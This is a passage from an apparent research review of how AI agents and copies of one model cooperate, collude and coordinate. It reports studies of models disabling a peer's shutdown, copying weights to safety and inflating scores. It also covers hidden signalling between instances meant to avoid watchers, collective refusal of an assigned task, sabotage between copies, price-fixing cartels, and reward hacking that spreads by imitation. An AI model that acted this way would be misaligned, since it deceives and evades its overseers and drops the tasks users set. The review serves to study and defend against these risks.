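The researchers then used real similarity scores, calculated from how often each pair of models gave the same answers on four benchmarks. As an alternative, they showed a model another model's answers and reasoning, but not its own answers, and asked it to judge how similar the two models were. The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma knowing only the resulting score.

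Models generally rated one another as highly similar. This may have been reasonable on three of the benchmarks, where measured agreement was also high, but their answers often differed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Players averaged 1.02 points when their similarity scores were based on measured agreement on that benchmark, barely more than the 1 point each player gets from mutual defection. The average rose to 1.62 when the scores were based on the models' own judgement of the same benchmark, compared with the 2 points each player earns from mutual cooperation.

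These judgements depended more on the judge than on the model being judged. That makes them nearly useless as a membership test, because if a judge rates almost every model as similar to itself, its ratings have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Written explanations seemed to influence the judges especially strongly. Similarity ratings fell when the judges saw only the other model's decisions.

### Shared reasoning without shared identity

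Telling a model that its partner is a copy indicates both who the partner is and how it is likely to choose. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) separated the two in experiments with seven frontier models, as part of an analysis of more than 200,000 decisions. The researchers told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy whose choices matched.

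If this holds generally, a model that seems to favour its copies is acting on a prediction of how its partner will behave. It would then have no special reason to help a copy it expected to act differently, such as one with opposing instructions. It could just as readily cooperate with an agent that had different weights but reasoned similarly. This would also fit Long and Teplica's neutral games, where telling players that their partner shared their name had only a small effect, and nothing told them that such a partner would contribute as they did.

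The result comes from strategic games, where the task is mostly to predict the other player, so it is weaker evidence about whether a model would give something up for a copy that had no choice to make. Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families, so an average across models may hide these differences.

### How training changes the answer

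Whether a model accepts the argument for cooperating with copies depends partly on its training. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026), a short research note, tested this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that score well. The experiment presented Kimi K2.6 with variants of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which its partner was explicitly another instance with the same weights and prompt. Each player gained 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 2 points and the cooperator lost 1.

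Kimi wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and each response's reward was its average score against the other 15. Suppose ten cooperate and six defect. A cooperating response is scored against nine cooperators and six defectors, and averages (9 − 6) / 15 = 0.2. A defecting response is scored against ten cooperators and five defectors, and averages 20 / 15 = 1.33. Training therefore strengthens defection, although every response would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. The method rewards each response separately for doing better than the others, much as a causal decision theorist would evaluate it.

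Before training, Kimi typically deliberated at length and then chose to cooperate, reasoning that the other instance would reach the same conclusion. After 70 training steps, its answers outside the game had also changed. It became 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. When asked whether cooperating with a copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma is irrational, it answered yes 18 times out of 20, up from none.

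This training was far more direct than anything a company is likely to use, and the note presents it as a demonstration that the effect can happen. Ordinary multi-agent training could have a weaker effect in the same direction. Other evidence suggests that advanced models currently lean the other way, toward decision theories that support cooperating with a copy. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models viewed evidential decision theory more favourably. In the Kimi experiments, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. That theory also supports cooperating with a copy, because it treats the choices of identical reasoners as logically linked. But these are stated opinions, and neither model had to play the game. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini may still be a poor guide to how larger models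 would play it.

### Protecting other AI models from shutdown

In all these games, a model could justify cooperating by the points it expected to win. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) studied a case with no such reward. They gave a model a routine job at a fictional company, set up so that doing the job properly would cause another AI model to be shut down. Nobody had asked the model to protect the other one, which they call its peer.

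*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication from later in 2026, describes the six scenarios. In two, the model had to grade the peer's failing work and could inflate the score. In another, it could also edit a settings file to turn off the shutdown mechanism. A fourth compared how the model behaved when it believed humans were monitoring it with how it behaved when it believed they weren't. In the last two, the model was moving or deleting files on a server that held the peer's weights, and could disobey its instructions by copying those weights to safety.

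Potter and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese companies, and all protected peers in at least some cases. Each model learned about its peer from a record of their past work together, which gave a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a good peer in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights elsewhere in up to 97%. Models protected bad peers too, though less often.

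The presence of a peer also affected how models protected themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown 31% of the time with a peer and 1% of the time without one. Unlike most of the other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task openly, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. Open refusal also obstructs the operator, but the operator knows about the problem and can act on it.

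The scenarios depended on the peer's conduct, and Potter and colleagues stress that models had been "merely informed of past interactions with a peer". A model can therefore be partial to another AI without recognizing it as a copy or judging how alike they are. This is a problem for defenders who hope that agents will betray one another unless they can establish a shared identity.

Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports critics' objection that the behaviour might not carry over to real work, because the results may reflect the structure of the experiment and the models may have recognized a simulation. The researchers partly answered this by running the file scenario in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, programs that developers use for real agents, where Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the weights. But the scenario was still artificial, so a model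 could have recognized it as a simulation there too.

Another dispute is over why models protect their peers. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute, quoted in *AI models lie, cheat and steal to protect other models* (2026), considers the idea of "model solidarity" too anthropomorphic. Yujin Potter partly agrees, and told critics that the team had never argued that models have a genuine motivation to preserve their peers. Kahn lists explanations the researchers leave open, including role-playing, patterns in the training data and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training.

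The difference in how the model treats good and bad peers is the most useful evidence here, because the task stays the same and only the history changes. A general habit of backing up files before deleting them would not produce this difference. But the model might also infer from a record of excellent teamwork that the agent is too valuable for the company to lose. Misreporting a score would still be wrong, but the model might be doing it to protect what it took to be the company's interests rather than its peer's.

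The replication tested five of the original models, with 50 runs per condition. The models again protected better peers more in most scenarios, but the rates were less stable. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the published figures, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with its own unchanged set-up, perhaps because Google had altered the model or the service behind it. The 99.7% figure is therefore not reliable evidence of a lasting property of that model.

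More reasoning raised the rate at which Gemini 3 Flash copied the weights but lowered it for GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In 99% of the Kimi K2.5 transcripts where the model misbehaved, it acknowledged the conflict with its instructions in its reasoning and gave a justification.

The replication's most informative change was to replace the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job if the model gave a low score. Across the four models tested, protection did not differ significantly between the human and the AI. Samples of this size could have missed a modest preference for AIs, but a strong one should have been detectable. The models seem to have been reluctant to let a colleague come to harm, whether human or AI. None of the replication's comparisons varied whether the peer had the same weights as the model judging it, so a copy might still receive extra protection.

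## Hidden signals between instances, and what they could prove

In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, researchers told each model how similar its partner was. Agents outside human control would have nobody to tell them, so a copy would have to signal that it was a copy, preferably without alerting anyone watching.

Steganography hides a message inside an ordinary-looking one so that an observer won't suspect there is a second message. Encryption makes a message unreadable but doesn't hide that it exists.

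A hidden signal might carry a message to a known recipient, help an agent find a partner among strangers, or prove that the sender is a copy. Suppose two escaped agents have agreed on a way to hide meeting times in routine emails. Investigators seize a server, find the scheme in one agent's notes, and use it to write to the other. That agent reads the hidden message correctly, but the message proves only that the sender knew the scheme.

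Motwani and colleagues found in 2024 that models had a limited but growing ability to communicate covertly. By June 2026, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues had concluded in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that the main obstacle was agreeing on a scheme without prior contact. In October 2026, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues reported in *Who Else Is In?* that instances of Gemini 2.5 Pro found unknown partners more often than chance without being told how, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 did not. The bystanders in each trial apparently ran the same model as the partners, so shared weights could not have distinguished partners from bystanders, and the successful pairs had instead identified a shared role.

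Reading a signal is also weak evidence of shared weights. In an exploratory test on 30 items, *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) compared receivers running the sender's model with receivers running a different one. The researchers had chosen items on which same-model receivers scored 100%, but receivers on other models still scored between 53% and 83% when the sender was Gemini 3.1 Pro or gpt-oss-120b. A correct reading would therefore be at most 1.2 to 1.9 times as likely from a same-model receiver as from another model, and the ratio would probably be lower on items not selected this way.

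### Choices that copies make alike

Two agents that have never been in contact can sometimes agree on a scheme, a place or a password because one option stands out to both. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match. Players choosing at random would match 1% of the time, but people do much better because they favour numbers such as 1, 50 and 100.

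Copies are unusually good at matching each other's answers. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others had to match another player.

| Players | Agreement when simply naming something | Agreement when trying to match |
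|---|---:|---:|
| Two people | 14% | 31% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% |

The models were partly reasoning about each other, since the number 1 made up 5.8% of their answers when they only had to name a number and 78.8% when they had to match the other player's number. Telling a model that the other player was an identical copy raised agreement by only 1.7 percentage points, so copies can evidently match each other's choices without being told that they are copies.

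Such a match is a weak test of membership. An agent that accepted any stranger who matched its choice would accept 72% of copies and 52% of agents on other models, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. An impostor with the same weights and prompt would also match 72% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for telling it from a genuine copy is exactly 1. Any signal that every copy would produce unaided, the impostor would produce too, because it has the same weights.

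An obvious signal also does little to exclude other models. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) put 96 short questions to 105 models. When told to pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. When asked for a tree, they said "oak" 95% of the time, so hearing "oak" could multiply the odds that the speaker is a copy by at most about 1.05.

An unusual answer would be better for telling models apart if the model gave it reliably. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs, while most other models gave different answers. But GPT-5.6 Terra, from a different company, also chose mango in all eight runs. Parikh found that related models share some rare answers when results are pooled by family, though eight samples per question were too few to distinguish any single pair of models from the rest.

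Copies also agree when they would do better not to. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), one player should have chosen between the two options at random with equal odds, so two instances in that role would have agreed half the time. When the models could reason but had no source of random numbers, the instances agreed at least 83% of the time, except for Gemini in one version of the game. A defender who had a population's weights and knew roughly what its members had been told could probably predict many of their secret choices by asking a copy. When the models had access to random numbers, agreement fell to about half the time for three of them, but Gemma 4 instances still agreed more than 90% of the time in two versions.

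### Meeting without an appointment

In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) tested whether copies could coordinate through focal points alone. Between 2 and 128 copies took the same quiz, each with only some of the answers. They could write on a shared wiki that had no search function or list of pages, so a copy could read another's notes only by choosing the same page title. The prompt forbade sharing answers and didn't mention that the other players were copies.

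Across five models, copies used another copy's answer in 17% of possible cases in groups of two and 56% in groups of 128. The rate rises with group size because a reader needs only one match. If each of eight writers independently had a 20% chance of choosing the reader's title, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. Predictions based on pairs had a median error of 2 percentage points for groups of up to 16. In groups of 32 or more, most models exceeded the prediction because copies had begun responding to what others had already written.

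The rate varied widely between models. With 128 copies, it was 93% for Gemma 3 27B and 13% for Qwen3-32B, which seldom posted its answers. Claude Opus 4.6, tested in groups of 16, never broke the rule against sharing.

When the researchers mixed Qwen3-8B with Gemma 3 27B, titles matched most often between copies of the same model. The mixed groups also shared fewer titles than the average for the single-model groups, weighted by each model's share of the mix. This is fairly good evidence that shared weights can sort agents into separate communities without any of them checking who the others are. However, the wiki didn't show who had written what, and a defender's instance of Qwen3-8B would have tended to arrive at the same pages as the other copies.

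### Conventions in large groups

Agents that can see one another's choices can settle on an option that didn't stand out at first. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) studied this in groups whose agents all ran the same model. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options, assigned at random. One agent at a time then saw a list of everyone else's choices and chose again, with no instruction to agree.

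For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first option roughly followed

P = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1],

where m is the first option's lead, as a share of the group, and β is the "majority force", or how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose 30 agents out of 50 favour the first option, so that m = (30 − 20) / 50 = 0.2. An agent with β = 0 ignores them and chooses it 50% of the time. With β = 1 the figure is 60%, and with β = 3 it is 77%. Each switch enlarges the majority that the next agent sees.

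Below β = 1 the group never settles. It reaches full agreement quickly only if β is above about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 3.5 for 1,000 agents. Since β usually falls as the group grows, most models have a maximum group size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no sign of a limit at 1,000. These are old models, and the limit tended to rise with ability, so current ones may well reach agreement in larger groups.

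*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reproduced the pattern and traced the limit to perception. Agents recognized a strong majority at any group size but had trouble recognizing a slim majority in a long list. Agreement is also slower when agents interact only locally. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), half of the groups had narrowed to three or fewer conventions within about 200 rounds, but only a minority had reached a single convention by round 400.

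De Marzo told the journalist Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that "a basic ingredient is in place" for coordination, but that the agents had not shown they could work together on complex tasks. They had no memory of earlier rounds, nothing to gain and no work to divide.

An arbitrary convention could identify members better than a focal point, because an outsider can't work out the convention alone. If all members choose option A and an outsider guesses between two options, a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.5 = 2. Ten independent conventions would give 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But agents learn a convention by watching others, so an impostor running any model could learn it the same way. A secret key would be harder to learn by watching, but it too would show only that the sender had the key.

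### Subliminal learning

A signal that worked only between models with the same weights would be much better evidence. Subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in July 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, seems at first to be such a signal.

Researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. Although this data never mentioned owls, the student often named the owl as its favourite animal after fine-tuning. The trait did not transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models.

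In their explanation, a model uses the same weights for everything it does, so whatever gives the teacher its trait also slightly changes the numbers it writes. If the student has the same starting weights, training it to reproduce those numbers tends to make it more like the teacher in general, including in the trait. In a model with different starting weights, the same numbers needn't have any connection to owls.

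Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect was fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, transfer was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on context. One student model, trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when its standing instructions were the same as in training, but in only 13% when they were blank. The untrained model's rate was 9%.

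The first part of that argument has not held up. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) adjusted the learning rate for each add-on size and found that smaller add-ons generally led to more transfer. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights could also transfer the trait, but it needed far more data.

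Later work has also qualified the claim that student and teacher must share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models whose developers had varied the starting weights and the order of the training data. They measured how often a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and how much its preference rose in those cases.

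| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All these rates are higher than chance would explain, so transfer doesn't require a shared base, but a shared base makes it much stronger. Other tests with different base models found little or no transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student learned to count letters somewhat better from a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but a student with a different base scored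 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

When Tang and colleagues trained students directly on the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of its finished text, sharing a base model with the teacher no longer gave an advantage. A preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. A preference can also pass between models through ordinary prose, though Feng and colleagues' results suggest that such prose still contains faint hints of the subject.

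None of this gives running agents a way to identify themselves to each other. The student changes because someone trains it, usually on thousands of examples, while an agent that only reads another agent's numbers keeps the same weights. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread through groups of agents, cites work on a similar effect between agents in conversation, so the effect may not require fine-tuning. But an agent whose preferences shifted without its noticing would still not have learned the other agent's identity.

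An agent with enough computing power could in principle use the effect to check a stranger by training a spare copy of itself on the stranger's output and seeing whether the copy picked up the stranger's known quirks. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 examples for each student, and preferences for some animals, such as the dolphin, didn't transfer at all. An impostor with the same weights would also pass the check, since its output would affect the spare copy just as a true member's would.

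## When copies collude and when they fight

Two copies of a model can choose the same password or page title without any contact, so they could also break a rule in the same way without agreeing to. This makes collusion between copies hard to identify. Even when agents are clearly colluding, it can be hard to tell whether being copies contributes to it.

### Collusion and its lookalikes

Suppose three agents that sell phone chargers on the same website all charge £20. They might have agreed on the price in private messages, which would be collusion. Two of them might have copied the third's public listing. Each might have arrived at £20 alone, because the same weights given the same costs tend to produce the same answer. Or a single owner might have told all three what to charge, in which case they are only following instructions. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would have to look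 at the agents' messages, what each agent saw before it set its price, and what its owner asked for.

Researchers also define collusion in different ways. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) define it by who gains. Agents collude when they change their behaviour so that each of them does better and the others do worse. By that definition, charger sellers who fix prices are colluding even if their owners approve. The definition used here depends on what operators would accept, which can be unclear in a market because a seller's owner may welcome an illegal profit.

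Pairs of copies can collude more often than mixed pairs even if no agent considers who its partner is. Suppose model A always joins a cartel when invited and model B never does. Every pair of A copies colludes and no pair of B copies does, so pairs of copies collude half the time on average, while mixed pairs never collude. A fair test of whether being copies matters therefore has to account for how willing each model is to collude in the first place, or change only what an agent believes about its partner. Most of the experiments below did neither.

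### Copies with conflicting tasks

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers had three copies of a Claude model rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. The copies did not know at first that the others existed. The researchers ran this 120 times for each model they tested, for four hours each time.

Copies of every model quickly concluded that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the machine, and disguised their own programs so the others would leave them alone.

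The outcome of the fights depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended when one copy locked the others out, or didn't end at all. The copies that made peace had usually worked out that the others had different instructions and weren't hostile. Many apologized, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide. Mythos-class models often locked the others out first and negotiated afterwards, so the more capable models weren't simply more peaceful.

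Sharing weights doesn't make agents allies when their tasks conflict. But the researchers didn't test teams that mixed different models, so it isn't known whether copies settle conflicts more easily than different models do. The researchers also didn't tell the agents that they were copies, and being told this changes how some models play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Operators wouldn't always want a truce, either. In several Mythos 5 runs, the copies agreed to hold a performance contest between the programming languages. The copy working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then conceded and abandoned their own instructions. If three customers had set those tasks, two would have found that their agent had agreed to drop their request without asking them.

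Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, describes a similar but unplanned fight. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, Anthropic set several Mythos 5 agents to work on maths problems and accidentally made them share files, tools and a limited allowance of requests to outside services. The agents "eliminated" others that were using the shared resources and tried to avoid being eliminated themselves. Anthropic did not explain how. The agents had no reason to oppose each other's answers, so scarcity alone seems to have been enough to start the conflict.

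The news article also describes agents acting together against their operators' wishes. Anthropic had asked a group of agents to look for training data that would make a model misbehave but that human reviewers probably wouldn't flag. The agents worked unsupervised and shared a notepad. After three days, a human noticed they were behind schedule. One agent had expressed discomfort about evading safety monitoring and written its objection in the notepad, and the others had then also refused to continue. Anthropic called this worrying because the pattern could cause more serious problems if it became widespread.

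The collective refusal is a poor example of collusion because the agents gained nothing by it and seem to have followed one agent's example rather than made a plan. IT之家 doesn't mention whether they all ran on the same model.

### Acting alike to everyone's cost

Anthropic also gives several examples of agents making the same choice without meaning to. When 30 agents built on one model started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their code branches the same name. In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

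Such agreement can be wasteful. In one experiment, agents had to share a system that could process only a few jobs, and they flooded it with requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Someone watching that system could easily have mistaken the traffic for a coordinated attack, although the agents were competing with each other.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, even though they could talk to each other, and they all lost points as a result. The argument for cooperating with a copy relies on similar players making the same choice, but here that choice was to defect.

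### Price cartels

In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same. The researchers told each agent to maximize its own profit. In this kind of market, called a Bertrand game, a seller can win customers by charging slightly less than its rivals, so competition should push prices down towards cost.

The agents began to collude almost immediately after they were given a private channel, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

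When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because a seller that is competing hard may also match the lowest price it sees. Prices that stayed well above cost would distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic gives no price levels for these games.

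The agents in both the pricing game and the coding experiment had separate goals, yet the sellers cooperated and the coding agents fought. The most likely reason is that all the sellers could profit from higher prices, whereas the program could end up in only one language.

Agents also form cartels with models from other companies. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a forum post, describes auctions with three buyers and three sellers, run with 13 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Each auction lasted eight rounds, and each agent's only goal was to maximize its profit. The agents could choose to message one another, and their instructions included no suggestions about what to write.

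Sellers used the messages to set minimum prices, warn each other not to undercut, and take turns making the best sale. Another model, OpenAI's o3, read the records and scored how illegal each agent's conduct was on a ten-point scale. The share of games with a score of 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, so the least and most collusive models came from the same company. When sellers couldn't message each other, some arranged prices with a buyer instead.

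The groups apparently mixed different models. For example, the post lists one game under both Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and another under both Qwen 3 and Grok 3 Beta. If the groups were mixed, the models didn't need shared weights to form a cartel. Copies might have colluded more, but the post doesn't compare these games with auctions among copies.

There are also reasons to be careful with the percentages. They rely on the judgement of one of the 13 models. The prompt told the agents that they were purely "an execution algorithm" and that another system handled risk checks, which may have led them to assume that obeying the law was not their responsibility. The agents had no rule against fixing prices, and the post leaves testing such a rule for later. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

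### Accepting an unfair advantage

The auction agents already had a channel they could misuse. Zeng and Rudzicz used two four-player games to test whether agents would accept such a channel when explicitly told it was unfair. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down, announce what they are, and may be challenged by the next player. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river.

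The researchers offered an agent either a private channel or private strategic hints to share with one other player. They described the offer as secret and unfair to everyone else, and the agent could refuse it without penalty. If the agent accepted, it chose a partner, who could also refuse.

Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. However, they often accepted the same tools when the researchers kept the offer private and exclusive but left out the language about unfairness.

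| Model | Tool | Accepted when described as unfair | Accepted when described neutrally |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Private channel | 0% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Private hints | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Private channel | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Private hints | 0% | 49% |

Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. This is a serious weakness, because anyone recruiting an agent into a scheme would have no reason to call it unfair. Wording could also lower acceptance. When the offer raised ethical concerns about using the tool, none of the eight larger models accepted more than 16% of the time.

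Some agents may have accepted the private channel out of deference. The game's designer made the original offer, and an agent could reasonably assume that a designer decides what the rules allow. When the researchers removed the designer from the offer, GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 52%, but most other models kept accepting.

Agents were evidently willing to collude with non-copies, since the only partners on offer were other models. For the same reason, the experiment couldn't test whether they would have preferred copies. GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 97% of the cases where it accepted the hints. Claude turned down every invitation, and only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to a working alliance.

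Pairs that did form an alliance were effective. In Liar's Bar, played by small models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, a private channel cut the colluders' rate of challenging other players from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score per game rose from 10.3 points to 31.8. In most of their messages, they revealed their cards or promised not to challenge each other.

### What keeps collusion going

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether a new copy of a model would collude with a copy that was already colluding, as it should if shared weights were enough to make agents collude. The test used pairs of agents that check each other's work.

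Each agent checked a short program for bugs, then accepted or rejected its partner's conclusion. The rules allowed it to accept only if it had received the complete record of its partner's tests. These records were at least 2,000 characters long, while the agents could exchange only two rounds of 200-character messages, so the rules always required a rejection. But an agent earned 10 points whenever its verdict matched the true quality of its partner's work, so accepting usually earned more points. Cahyono counted a round as collusive if both agents accepted.

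Both agents in each pair ran on the same model, either GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Pairs that never received a reward never colluded. For each model, Cahyono took 15 rewarded pairs that had colluded twice, saved their histories, and restarted each one under different conditions. The table gives the share of rounds in which both agents accepted after the restart.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
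|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reward stopped, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stopped, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stopped, one memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The third row shows how much the agents' behavior depended on their memory. After it was wiped, both went back to following the rule, even though their weights hadn't changed.

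In the last row, one agent was a newcomer, a copy of its partner with no memory of their collusion. The newcomer never accepted unverified work, but its partner kept doing so in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts for the three models. When Cahyono told the GPT-6-Luna colluders that their partner was new and remembered nothing, they still accepted unverified work 73% of the time.

This persistence looks more like a belief that a summary is good enough evidence than like loyalty. Cahyono gave the colluders a way to send complete records and then made one agent's work faulty. The other agent accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases, far less often than it would have if it had wanted to protect its partner.

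It is debatable whether the original behaviour was collusion. Only nine of the 45 pairs had explicitly agreed to relax the rule by the time they first accepted each other's work. The other 36 had relaxed it without open agreement, which is close to each agent making the same choice independently. Cahyono considers accepting a summary a reasonable adaptation to an impossible rule, but harder to justify once the reward has gone.

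### Cheating by example

Agents can also pick up a forbidden method by seeing another agent use it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault.

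When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. All these agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.6-Luna, so a difference in weights can't explain the gap.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 copies. Each copy could see the previous code of six neighbours, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Copies with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the second, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread must depend heavily on the task.

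The agents in a network like this were mostly imitating one another, though an observer might see a conspiracy. In a separate test, Vaid had the cheater recommend its method in the team chat, and 53 of 84 agents cheated, about the same as the 54 of 84 that cheated without the recommendation. A warning from an honest agent cut the number to 18. Official approval had a much stronger influence than the cheater's advice. When Vaid told lone agents in one sentence that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents that had an empty record and weren't told this, only 4 of 68 did.

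The copies also didn't cover for one another. When another GPT-5.6-Luna agent reviewed the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 used it or something like it. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that agents in a real incident in 2026 likewise used exploits that others had posted on a message board.

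As in Cahyono's experiments, the effect faded without the agent's memory. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they were still in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. New copies that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time.

### Replacing a copy with a different model

In a comparison that most of this research lacks, Cahyono replaced one of two colluding copies while the reward continued. The newcomer ran either the same model or a different one and took over its predecessor's name, and nobody told the remaining copy about the change. Other pairs consisted of two newcomers. The table shows how many pairs colluded at least twice within five rounds, with each model weighted equally.

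| Pair | Two newcomers | One colluder and one newcomer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copies of one model | 47% | 79% |
| Two different models | 42% | 77% |

Chance could easily produce differences of 5 and 2 percentage points in samples of this size. Having an experienced colluder in the pair made a large difference, but whether the two agents were copies hardly mattered. In one combination, collusion was more common between different models. GPT-6-Luna colluders resumed colluding in 12 of 15 runs with a DeepSeek newcomer, but in only 15 of 30 with a copy of themselves. The DeepSeek model quickly learned to accept summaries regardless of its partner.

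Older pricing programs learn by trial and error against a particular rival, and Cahyono cites work in which their collusion broke down when a new rival arrived. The language models, by contrast, had learned something they could apply to any partner. Cahyono also cites a study by Keppo and colleagues in which collusion survived between language models of different sizes.

Vaid's results support the same conclusion. After seeing one accepted cheat, 96% of GPT-5.6-Luna agents cheated, compared with 44% of those that had seen none. For GPT-4.1 the two rates were 86% and 9%, and for GPT-5.6-Terra they were 58% and 17%. Seeing a cheat also affected two small open models from Meta and Alibaba. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The model an agent ran on mattered a great deal because some models cheat more readily than others, but a teammate's cheat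 could still spread to models with different weights.

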